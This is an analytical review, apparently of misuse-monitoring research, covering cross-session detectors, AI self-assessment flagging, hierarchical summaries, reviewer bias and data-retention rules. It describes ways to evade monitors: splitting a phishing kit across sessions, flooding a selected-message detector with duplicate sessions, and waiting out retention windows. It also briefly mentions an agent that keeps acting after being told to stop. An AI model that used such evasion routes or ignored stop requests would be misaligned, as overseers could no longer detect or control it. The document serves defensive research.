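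The effect varied a great deal between models, so the averages don't describe all of them. Dividing a task into separate sessions helped the attacker against some models but made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the individual features imply that it never reached the threshold for either goal, however the attacker asked.

Magnet starts with a list of capabilities written by experts, who also specify which ones each type of attack requires. A capability here means something the user obtained, such as a working login form or code that sends email. For each session, a model reads the assistant's output and marks every capability on the list as 1 if the session produced it and 0 if it didn't. This gives a binary vector $v_j$ for session $j$. A program combines the vectors for the whole account:

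$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

The symbol $\lor$ is a bitwise OR, which means that an item in the account's inventory $V$ is 1 if it was 1 in any session. If $R_a$ is the set of capabilities that attack $a$ requires, Magnet flags the account when

$$\frac{\text{number of items in } R_a \text{ marked 1 in } V}{\text{number of items in } R_a} \ge \tau$$

for at least one attack. The developer chooses the threshold $\tau$.

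For example, suppose experts divide a phishing kit into four items and the developer sets the threshold at 75%:

| Session | Target's email address | Login page | Password-reset email | Web hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Site migration | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Holiday plans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. New version of the login page | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Search for a business contact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
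| 5. Customer email | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Account inventory** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

The account has one item after the first three sessions, two after the fourth and three after the fifth, when Magnet flags it. The holiday plans and the second login page change nothing. If the monitor had averaged a harm score over the sessions instead, the holiday plans would have lowered the average. A reviewer can also see from the inventory which components the account has and which one is missing.

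Magnet ignores the user's prompts because a user can describe almost any request as homework or routine maintenance. A working login form is the same whatever reason the user gave for it. Azarafrooz argues nearly the opposite, that monitors should concentrate on prompts. He is right that the output can't contain more information about the user's goal than the prompt and the model's other inputs did, but a monitor may find explicit in the output what it would otherwise have to infer. With the click farm, though, Magnet would miss the advertisements because they appear in the screenshots, which are part of the prompt.

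### How well did Magnet work?

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 test cases. One detector judged each session separately, and the other selected the 20 messages closest in meaning to descriptions of known attacks and judged them together. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The harmless cases came from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
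|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 selected messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

(Magnet's precision here follows from its recall and F1 score.)

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. Both methods that did this detected far more attacks than the detector that judged each session separately, with about the same precision. Magnet and the selected messages differed much less, by three percentage points of recall. If half of the 336 cases were attacks, that is about five attacks, which could easily be chance.

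About half the test cases were attacks, so precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer. But the tests counted a flag on a failed attack as a false positive, which lowered the measured precision, although a developer would probably want to know about the attempt. The F1 scores can't be compared with Azarafrooz's, which he calculates from the false-positive rate instead of precision.

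Isak and Dressman then tried to confuse the detectors. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of them, although the paper's introduction claims that it weakened the selected-message detector. They also copied one session from each attack many times, so that the copies would crowd the other parts out of the 20 places. Recall on a sample of 100 attacks was:

| Copies of one session | 20 selected messages | Magnet |
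|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

These numbers are noisy. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 62% at 15 copies, even though copying a session shouldn't reduce it. Marking the same item twice doesn't change the inventory. The model may have marked the same sessions differently on different runs. With only 100 attacks, each figure is also uncertain by about nine points in either direction.

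The selected-message detector's fall to 44% at 20 copies is harder to dismiss, especially since 20 copies of a single message could fill all 20 places. But a developer could probably prevent most of the drop by removing near-identical messages before ranking them. Azarafrooz's program already merges similar messages and has 50 places, so it might not have the same weakness.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond these tests. The tests covered only two types of harm, and experts had already divided both into components for the checklist. The inventory could be empty for an attack that nobody had listed. The experiments also assumed each attacker used a single user ID.

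### Inventories that only grow

Because Magnet never removes an item, an innocent account tends to accumulate them over time. Suppose a web developer has a 1% chance in each session of obtaining each of the four phishing items for legitimate reasons, independently of the others. The chance of having at least three of the four is about 0.3% after 10 sessions and about 53% after 100. A business that sends all its customers' requests through one API key would probably fill the inventory within a day.

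A developer could raise the threshold to 100%, but would then catch the phisher only after they had everything. Items could instead expire after a month, which would keep innocent users' inventories smaller but let an attacker escape by waiting. Isak and Dressman don't test inventories that cover months of ordinary use. They added harmless sessions only to attack cases, which tested whether the detectors still found the attacks but couldn't show how often a long innocent history triggers a flag.

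More importantly, the inventory doesn't record whether the items belong to one plan. To find out, a reviewer would have to read the original sessions or a record that contains more than ones and zeros.

### Asking the model that answered

In October 2026, Anthropic described a method in which Claude judges its own conversations. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude writes a short self-assessment that the user doesn't see, immediately after its response. The assessment can include the reason for flagging the conversation, the category of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused. The system has been running since June on a large share of Claude's traffic and is available on every model since Claude Fable 5. It flags conversations for later investigation but doesn't block anything itself.

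A self-assessment can take much less computation than a summary by a separate model. When a language model processes a text, the developer can cache the intermediate results and reuse them if the next text begins the same way. A self-assessment begins with the entire conversation Claude has just processed, so with caching, Claude would only have to process the instruction to assess it and then write a few fields. A separate summarizer would have to process all 50,000 tokens of a click-farm interaction from the start.

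Caching works less well for selected messages, because new messages keep changing the order. In Azarafrooz's tests, on average only the first 44% of the list stayed the same from one check to the next, and the monitor had to reprocess everything after the first change.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 1%.

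The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another classifier, not detection of verified misuse. A conversation that fooled both Claude and the classifier wouldn't count as a miss. The same things could easily fool both, although the classifier didn't take part in the conversation. A user who persuades Claude that a harmful request is legitimate may get both the answer and a clean assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around its safeguards.

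BusinessToday describes flags on individual conversations but doesn't mention a step that combines them by account. Anthropic could add one fairly easily, and it would help detect some kinds of misuse. For example, if a user tried hundreds of versions of the same forbidden request, the account would have a long list of flags in one category, many of them marked as refusals.

It would help much less with the click farm or a carefully divided phishing kit. Claude would judge most of those conversations harmless, and the fields BusinessToday lists have no obvious place for the website, the advertiser or the type of page that Claude built. Combining the assessments would therefore have the same problems as combining classifier scores.

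### Adding a checklist to the written note

None of these experiments tested free-text hierarchical summaries. Isak and Dressman argue that a summarizer has no way to identify which harmless details to keep, but the detector they tested against Magnet kept selected messages and wrote no summaries. Their results therefore show that looking across sessions helps, but not whether a written note is better or worse than a checklist.

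Written summaries and checklists probably do better at different things. A checklist is more dependable for anything on it. A model summarizing the user's intent might write "helped with a site migration" and leave out that the session also produced a login page. If the checklist has an item for login pages, the model has to record whether the session produced one, though it may get the answer wrong.

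A written note can record facts that a checklist doesn't cover, for example that the login page and the email imitate the same dental insurer, which is strong evidence that they belong together. It can also describe an unfamiliar kind of activity. A list of capabilities would be a poor way to detect the click farm, because it has no set of components to collect. Notes about hundreds of unrelated advertisements would still reveal the pattern.

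A developer can keep both written notes and a checklist. Interaction summaries already have a structured format, so the checklist could be added to them. Reading the session takes nearly all the compute, and answering a few dozen yes-or-no questions would add little. A program could then combine the answers and pick out accounts that have most of the components of an attack. A model could read those accounts' notes to judge whether the components belong to one plan. This would clear many of the web developers whose inventories had filled up over the years, provided the notes recorded what each page or email was for.

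The notes would also be useful when the checklist changes. Suppose experts add a new type of fraud in June. The May checklist didn't include that fraud's components, so its answers can't be used to identify accounts that had already obtained them. A model could search the May notes instead, reading about 300 tokens per interaction, but it would find only what the summarizer had happened to mention.

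Isak and Dressman's 336 cases would be a good place to test this. The same model could write a note on each session and then judge each account from its notes, with and without the checklist answers. Repeating the test with phishing removed from the checklist would measure how much each method depends on experts having anticipated the attack.

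## How reliable is a verdict that rests on several layers of machine judgment?

By the time a reviewer opens an account's original interactions, models have already made four judgments about it. The reviewer makes the fifth. Each step tends to go wrong in its own way, as these invented examples show:

| Step | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model summarizes each interaction | It leaves out a detail that seems unimportant | The notes on a click farm omit how long Claude waited |
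| A model combines the notes | It describes the common activity and drops the rare | The report omits nine spreadsheet updates among 391 clicks |
| The model assigns a harm level | It misjudges an ambiguous or unfamiliar pattern | It rates the click farm "low" because it resembles ad testing |
| The model chooses citations | It picks the interactions that best fit its conclusion | It cites the three oddest clicks of a genuine ad tester |
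| A person confirms or rejects the report | They accept its explanation too readily | They see fraud in the tester's ordinary clicks |

The models also work from text written by the person they are monitoring, who may be trying to mislead them.

### Omissions and inventions

An invented claim is fairly easy to correct. If a usage summary includes a false claim that Claude bought explosive precursors in interaction 212, the reviewer can open that interaction and see that it didn't. Omissions are harder to catch. If the note on interaction 212 leaves out a real purchase, the purchase will also be missing from the usage summary and its citations, and the harm level won't account for it. Someone would have to reread the original interaction to find it, and they would have no reason to do so based on the notes.

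*MaxIM* (2026) analyzes a similar design, in which a model keeps one running summary and updates it as new material arrives. The model works only from its previous summary and the newest material, so any relevant detail it drops is lost unless that detail appears again. A dropped detail about a single purchase is therefore more likely to stay lost than one about a click farm, whose activity repeats all day.

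Omissions at the second stage are easier to repair, because the notes still exist. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a method for synthesizing large collections of documents, separately checks each summary against the points extracted from the sources to find "orphans", the points that the summary dropped. The number of orphans stayed high on every pass and tended to rise, partly because the check was deliberately strict and partly because the model rewrote its summaries from scratch each time. But *ReadingMachine* also suggests that language models don't keep track of which claims they have kept or dropped. If so, asking a model whether its own summary is complete is a poor test. A developer could instead list the notes that differ most from the rest of an account's notes and check separately whether the usage summary mentions each one.

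Another option is to give the second-stage model some of the original text. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tried this with long documents, including novels. Coverage was better when the model kept the lower-level summaries while merging than when it replaced them with source passages, which tended to make the result too specific. So originals are probably most useful as a supplement to the notes. They also wouldn't help with interaction 212 if the model uses the notes to choose which originals to open, because nothing in the notes would lead it to that one.

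Hallucinations are common in summaries if small ones are counted. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of 192 dialogue summaries, and 29.7% left out at least one turn that they should have included. Anthropic's raters judged 96% of interaction summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The two results are compatible because *DIAL-SUMMER* counts every error, while Anthropic's figures include summaries with minor deficiencies. A summary that gets an advertiser's name wrong, for example, can still lead to the right verdict.

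*HALoGEN* (2025) found that when the more capable models it tested hallucinated in a summary, 83% of the errors came from misreading the source text and 17% from adding an outside fact. Those models are now old, but the distinction is still useful. A reviewer can check a misreading against the original, though it takes some care. Suppose a user asks Claude to report a fraudulent advertisement and the note records that Claude posted one. The original contains the same advertisement, website and product, so a reviewer who skims it may think it confirms the note.

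It is also risky to judge summaries only by the verdicts they lead to, which was roughly the standard Hsu and Tan proposed. *MaxIM* argues that a model optimized solely to predict the right answer can succeed by inventing plausible text that goes with that answer. For example, a note could lead to the correct verdict on the click farm while falsely reporting that its owner mentioned being paid per click. Anthropic used a much milder form of optimization when it revised its summarizer's prompt to bring the harm levels closer to reviewers' ratings. A developer doing this should still check separately that the notes are true.

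Combining many notes can filter out some hallucinations. *RGMem* (2025), a memory system for language agents, moves a claim to a more general level only if it occurs often enough. In a worked example, a hallucinated fact about a user's travels stays at the bottom level because nothing else supports it. But the same rule would discard a true report of an explosives purchase that happened only once. A monitor can therefore ignore an uncorroborated claim that would be harmless even if true, but it should send an uncorroborated report of something dangerous to a person, who can quickly settle the matter by reading the original.

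### Losses across the stages

Suppose that the interaction summaries keep the decisive evidence in 98% of misuse cases, that the usage summary mentions it in 90% of those, and that the model then assigns a high enough harm level in 90% of what remains. These numbers are illustrative. The share of misuse that reaches a reviewer is

$$0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.79$$

Three stages that each seem accurate together lose about one real case in five. If the reviewer then recognizes 95% of those that remain, the system catches 75% of all real cases.

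The multiplication is exact only if the developer measures each stage on the cases that reached it. If the developer instead tests every stage on one common set of cases, the true result depends on how much the failures overlap. It would be 90% if the stages all failed on the same cases, and 78% if no two stages missed the same one.

A stage recall of 90% isn't especially pessimistic. OpenAI reported 84% recall on one test set for the monitor that checks for dangerous questions to ChatGPT Agent, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documents.

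*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the AI agents Uber's employees use. A cheap first model screens every session and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which can look up source code, company policies and known attack techniques. On a benchmark with 42 attacks, the full system detected 67%. When the researchers removed the first stage and sent every session to the second model, it detected about 81%, so the first stage was screening out attacks that the second would have caught.

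The first stage therefore lost about one in six of the attacks that the second would have caught, even though it had instructions to pass on anything doubtful. Without it, however, the system produced two false positives instead of none and cost 29% more per task. The first stage was a filter rather than a summarizer, but it illustrates the same problem, since the better model never received what the cheaper one had filtered out.

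The same multiplication should include the sampling rate. The ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a rate of 0.2% for one category of Anthropic's internal traffic. If the evidence is in a single interaction in that category, even a flawless monitor would have a one in 500 chance of reading it. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened in this category.

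The effect of an incomplete summary depends on how the evidence is distributed. If 98% of summaries are complete, an account with 300 of them has about six incomplete ones. This hardly matters for the click farm, because the other 294 summaries describe the same activity. If the evidence lies in one interaction, there is a 2% chance that the only useful summary is incomplete. If a task is divided into five parts, there is about a 10% chance that the summary of at least one part is incomplete.

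Those chances hold only if the bad notes are scattered at random. If the summarizer can't read small text in screenshots, or handles one language badly, all 300 notes on an affected account could have the same gap. The average would be 98% if every account had six bad notes, but also if 2% of accounts had nothing but bad notes. Repetition gives no protection in the second case. A developer would have to report completeness by account, language and type of task, as well as overall, to distinguish the two cases.

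### One alarm among hundreds

Long chains of judgment lose real cases, so it is tempting to use a shorter one and flag an account whenever any single interaction sets off a classifier. The trouble is that busy customers give the classifier many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless interactions, the chance that a harmless account with 500 interactions gets at least one flag is

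$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

At these illustrative rates, the rule would flag 39% of harmless accounts of that size.

*Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes a defense against people who copy a model by collecting its answers, raises the same concern about heavy users. In a simulation of 500 harmless sessions of 50 medical queries each, the defense wrongly triggered in 21 sessions (4.2%) at one threshold. A stricter threshold reduced the rate to 1.3%.

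The 39% also depends on errors being independent, and in practice they probably cluster. A nurse who asks about overdoses may trigger a classifier every week, while an accountant never does. If all the false alarms came from 5% of harmless accounts, the rule could flag at most that 5%, but each of those accounts would get about ten alarms.

A developer could require three alarms before flagging an account. If errors are independent, this would reduce the share of harmless accounts flagged from 39% to about 1.4%. But it wouldn't help the nurse, and it would miss someone who makes a single extremely dangerous request. It also wouldn't catch the click farm, which never sets off an alarm.

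Averaging the scores has the opposite weakness, since ordinary activity dilutes a few suspicious events. *TRACK* (2026) studied this trade-off in money laundering, where banks also judge an account from many transactions. It kept the models and thresholds fixed and added more ordinary activity to innocent accounts. Models that averaged over the account could change their scores substantially as the history grew. Models that first processed the transactions and then selected the most relevant ones kept a low false-positive rate that didn't rise steadily. So a system that judges the account as a whole need not raise more false alarms as activity grows.

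Hierarchical summarization also judges the account as a whole. A model that reads all the nurse's notes together can recognize the nurse's job and treat ten alarming questions as ordinary work. Any of the 500 notes could still contain an invented detail, so the benefit depends on the model weighing each note against the rest. Telling the model to report only the most harmful-looking note would bring back most of the 39%.

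### When almost everyone is innocent

If misuse is rare, most flagged accounts will be false positives even when the monitor's error rate per account is low. Suppose 100 of a developer's million accounts are misusing the model, and the monitor has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would correctly flag about 80 accounts and wrongly flag about 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
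| Misuse | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

About 7% of the flags are correct. Raising recall to 100% would increase this to only 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would increase it to 44%. When misuse is this rare, most of the improvement in precision has to come from clearing innocent accounts.

Snowflake, a company that sells a data platform, published a rare example of what happens when people check such flags. Its detector reads the ordered steps of an agent session and looks for cybersecurity misuse. Staff reviewed 610 flagged sessions from the company's internal data:

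| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorized work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision is therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved session turns out to be real. The similarity to the illustrative 7% is a coincidence, since Snowflake doesn't know its base rate. Snowflake also produced these figures itself, for a product it is developing and selling as a vendor, and says they don't represent production accuracy. Precision on customers' sessions could be higher or lower, because Snowflake's engineers presumably do a lot of legitimate security work.

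Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector already read whole sessions, but reviewers also used evidence of who had authorized the work. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for such context. A usage summary can also lack this context, because it can't include a contract that the user never mentioned to Claude.

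Uber had a similar experience, although a much higher proportion of its alerts were correct. Its system, described by Li and colleagues, had no false positives on 260 harmless benchmark tasks, but in daily use analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false positives. Another 17% were for real attack behavior without malice, mainly by Uber's own security testers, and 34% were for real problems, most often exposed passwords or keys.

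Zero false positives in 260 tasks is consistent with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean roughly 100 false alerts among the 10,000 sessions Uber monitors each day. Real sessions were also more complicated than the benchmark, and many of the false positives came from agents analyzing large codebases. Li and colleagues point out that many of these were cautious referrals of complex but harmless sessions, which aren't quite the same as mistaken verdicts, but an analyst still had to read them.

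### Misuse that nobody flags

Reviews like Snowflake's and Uber's measure precision but not recall, since they cover only flagged sessions. Customers' complaints don't measure recall either. Appeals can reveal wrongful bans, such as the 42,000 that Anthropic overturned in the first half of 2026, but an offender who was never flagged has no reason to appeal.

A monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, because an absence of flags can mean either that there was no misuse or that nothing was being monitored. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting disabled Anthropic's biology classifiers on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The same setting disabled the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that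 time.

Anthropic could repair this only because it still had the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 were deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

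That is reassuring about the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading a sample of the transcripts it passed, so the review has the same blind spot as the monitor it replaced. But if Anthropic knows how many of the deliberate tests asked for dangerous biological information, it can estimate recall by counting how many of those Sonnet 5 flagged.

People can look for missed misuse by reading a random sample of unflagged accounts. This works well if the monitor is missing a lot, but badly if misuse is rare. In the example with a million accounts, the monitor misses 20 offenders among almost 999,000 unflagged accounts. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have only a 2% chance of finding an offender. Finding none would be consistent with as many as 3,000 missed offenders, in which case recall would be below 3% instead of 80%.

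A developer can learn more from the same reading time by reading more of the accounts that narrowly avoided a flag or share unusual features with confirmed offenders, then weighting the results to correct for that selection. It should still read some accounts at random, because the others come mainly from places where it already expects misuse.

Planted test cases measure recall more precisely, but only for the kinds of misuse they imitate. Suppose staff create 100 accounts that imitate click farms and divided phishing kits, mix them into ordinary traffic, and the monitor flags 80. Recall on that kind of misuse is then probably between 71% and 87%. Since the staff know what they planted, they can also trace each piece of evidence through the notes, the usage summary and the harm level to see where it was lost. If most of it is already missing from the notes, a better second-stage model won't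 help.

Planted cases contain only what the staff thought of, so they can't measure recall on new kinds of misuse. They may also be easier to detect than real cases, since someone who creates 100 fake accounts in a week probably won't give each one a believable six-month history. Outsiders can reduce the first problem. According to the ai.rud.is commentary, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

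Software failures need separate treatment. Snowflake records model errors and malformed outputs as failures instead of marking those sessions harmless. If a summarizer crashes on a very long interaction, the account's notes should likewise show the gap. Otherwise, an attacker's longest sessions might go unexamined.

### How a summary can steer its reader

The final human check is less independent than it is meant to be, because Anthropic's reviewers read the usage summary first and already have an explanation in mind when they turn to the original interactions. A reviewer who has just read that an account varies its waiting times "to imitate human visitors" will probably see a 23-second wait as a sign of fraud. Without the summary, they might have assumed the page was slow to load. A confident, well-organized summary makes this worse, because language models can write as fluently about a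 wrong conclusion as about a correct one.

Reviewers who read the summary first are also less likely to notice when it wrongly makes an account look innocent. If the summary describes a click farm as advertisement testing and the reviewer finds that convincing, they have no reason to open the underlying interactions.

The same problem affects the precision and recall that Sumers and colleagues measured, because the reviewers whose judgments served as the standard had already read the summaries. Suppose that 60 of 100 flagged accounts are misusing the model, and that reviewers confirm all 60, but the summaries also lead reviewers to confirm 10 of the other 40. The measured precision would be 70%, while the true precision is 60%. Sumers and colleagues don't report whether anyone judged the accounts without the summaries.

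A developer could test whether summaries steer reviewers by giving some accounts to two people, one who sees the summaries and one who sees only the original interactions. If they usually agree, the summaries aren't steering people much. This takes more work than an ordinary review because one reviewer has to work without summaries, but a few dozen accounts would reveal a large effect.

Snowflake requires its reviewers to write a reason for every decision and lets them answer that they need more context. The 26 unresolved sessions suggest that reviewers use this option. If they had been able to choose only between guilty and innocent, some of those sessions would presumably have counted as confirmed.

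### Shared mistakes between models

A second model that checks the first costs much less than a second reviewer and can, in principle, greatly improve precision. Suppose this model examines the roughly 1,080 flagged accounts in the earlier example, keeps 90% of the offenders and clears 95% of the innocent accounts. That leaves 72 offenders and 50 innocent accounts, so precision rises from 7% to 59%.

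But this assumes that the second model is no more likely to misjudge these innocent accounts than any others, even though the first model has already misjudged all of them. If half of them belong to security researchers whose work both models mistake for an attack, the second model will reliably clear only the other half. About 525 innocent accounts then remain flagged, and precision is only 12%.

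Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models share mistakes. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever a majority of 100 people had chosen. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, he used

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

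where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors were unrelated, $\bar{\phi}$ would be 0 and nine models would be worth nine votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, a pair of models with this correlation is worth about 1.4.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, compared with an expected count of less than one if errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

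People often disagree about the sentence pairs, so the results may not carry over to click farms. However, Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a task of choosing the better of two AI responses. Human annotators did better on the sentence pairs, with 5.8 effective votes, apparently in groups of the same size. This gives some reason to value a human check even if an individual reviewer is no more accurate than a model.

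Choosing a more capable model, or one of a different type, doesn't reliably solve the problem:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and both kinds were often wrong on the same cases.
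- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make errors more independent, and proposes giving less weight to agreement between models known to make the same mistakes.

In the published version of hierarchical summarization, Claude wrote the notes about its own interactions. A later stage that also used Claude would probably miss some of the same things.

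Panels can still help a little. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the French AI safety center CeSIA had GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 vote on whether prompts were harmful. The panel detected 94% of the harmful prompts, versus 90% for the best single model, and had the second-lowest false-positive rate. The test used only 100 prompts, including harmless ones, so the improvement is a handful of prompts at most.

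A second model is likely to add more if it has different information from the first. If both models read the same notes, an omission in the notes misleads both. A second model that reads the original interactions could catch the omission, and few enough accounts are flagged to make this practical. It could also receive facts that the first model lacked, such as a security firm's registration details. But this would help only with accounts that the first model flagged. To find accounts that the first model missed, the second model would also have to read some of the unflagged ones.

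Anthropic uses a second stage to reduce false positives when it monitors its internal traffic. According to the ai.rud.is commentary, this leaves about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read. The commentary doesn't report how many runs the second stage dismisses, or how many of those dismissals anyone checks.

### The alternative to machine summaries

These errors would be a strong reason to have people read the traffic instead, but there is too much of it. Suppose each of the million accounts had 300 interactions and a person needed one minute to read each one. Reading everything once would take five million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 2,500 people. It would also expose far more private conversations to employees.

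Without machine summaries or something similar, most accounts would get no review across sessions. A classifier would still examine each interaction, and it may well be the better tool for misuse that is obvious in one conversation, because it reads the original and involves fewer judgments. But it does poorly on tasks divided across sessions. In Isak and Dressman's experiments, the detector that judged sessions separately was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed more than half the attacks. A chain that misses one case in five would be an improvement, although nobody has published a measurement showing that hierarchical summarization does that well.

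Low precision is also less of a problem when flags are used only to choose which accounts to read. In the illustrative example, one account in 10,000 is misusing the model, compared with about one in 13 flagged accounts. At ten minutes per account, a team could review the flagged accounts in 180 hours, whereas reviewing every account would take about 167,000. The reviewers would find 80 offenders and clear about 1,000 innocent customers, most of whom would never know that anyone had looked. If the developer banned every flagged account without review, it would ban those innocent customers along with the offenders.

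## Who stores the records, reviews the flags and acts on the account?

A reviewer can clear an innocent account only if somebody has kept its interactions and lets the reviewer read them. Many large businesses had agreements with AI developers that ruled out both. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing a request, so its staff can't review them later. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they handle confidential information.

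A developer can still run a classifier on each request under ZDR, but to compare a request with one from three weeks earlier, it needs some record of the earlier one. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behavior over time without retaining some information.

A developer could store a 300-token note on each interaction and delete the original text. However, a note that names the company a phishing email imitates still describes what the customer wrote, so a bank would probably object to it for the same reasons. A bare classifier score reveals much less, but scores aren't enough to distinguish the click farm from the software tester. Once the developer deletes the originals, reviewers also can't check the notes against them.

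The developer also has to decide how long to keep the records, since an attacker can split a task into parts and wait until the developer has deleted the early ones before continuing. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for a "meaningful period of time" but doesn't claim that 30 days is the right number. Keeping records longer would help the developer catch more of the attackers who wait, but it would also leave more data for a thief to steal.

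### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses with zero data retention. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the business data. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in some circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. After 30 days Anthropic deletes the data, unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

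The rule caused particular trouble on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that gives businesses access to models from several developers. Until then, customers' prompts had never left AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with only one retention setting, which sent the data to Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that sharing this data destroyed the main reason for using Bedrock. He also complained that the setting went live in the same minute as the models, without warning to security teams.

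Regulated companies would have had to amend contracts, list Anthropic as another processor of their data and reconsider the legal basis for each use. Farris worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic. One Reddit commenter had an agreement with AWS covering health data but none with Anthropic, and a German commenter called the rule a deal breaker. These few comments don't show how many customers objected. Anthropic had written in an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

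These objections are mostly about who holds the data and who may read it. Few dispute that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic has since conceded on both storage and access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, by November AWS stored Fable 5's traffic itself, didn't share it with Anthropic, and did any human review of flagged traffic.

Bedrock's rules for most of OpenAI's models are less demanding. AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full ZDR. This exposes far fewer conversations. But AWS would keep none of the click farm's requests, since no classifier would flag them, and would not keep most of a carefully divided phishing kit.

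### Two systems that keep the content with the customer

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, about a week after Anthropic's risk report. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23.

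The following comparison draws on OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, and the November reports by Metz and Abdullahi:

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the content | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's | The customer's cloud account |
| Holder of the encryption keys | The customer | The customer |
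| What the monitor reads | Related interactions, over an unstated period | A rolling window of stored traffic, of unstated length |
| What the developer receives | The alert's category and severity | An alert and metadata |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| How the customer can contest a flag | By choosing to share content with OpenAI | By reporting its findings to Anthropic |

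Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what Private Safety Processing might catch. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. OpenAI also wants the system to detect when an agent keeps acting after its user tells it to stop.

Neither company has said its system uses hierarchical summarization. The monitoring software could write usage summaries in the customer's storage, but sending them to the developer would largely defeat the purpose, because they describe the content the customer wants to keep private.

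The customer's encryption keys protect stored text from the developer's employees, but the monitoring software presumably has to decrypt the text to analyze it. Privacy therefore also depends on who can change that software and how much information its alerts can contain. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September but doesn't appear to have published one by late November. Without it, as The Next Web points out, outsiders can't check the claim that the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content. According to Metz, OpenAI is also in the early stages of testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its technology processes them.

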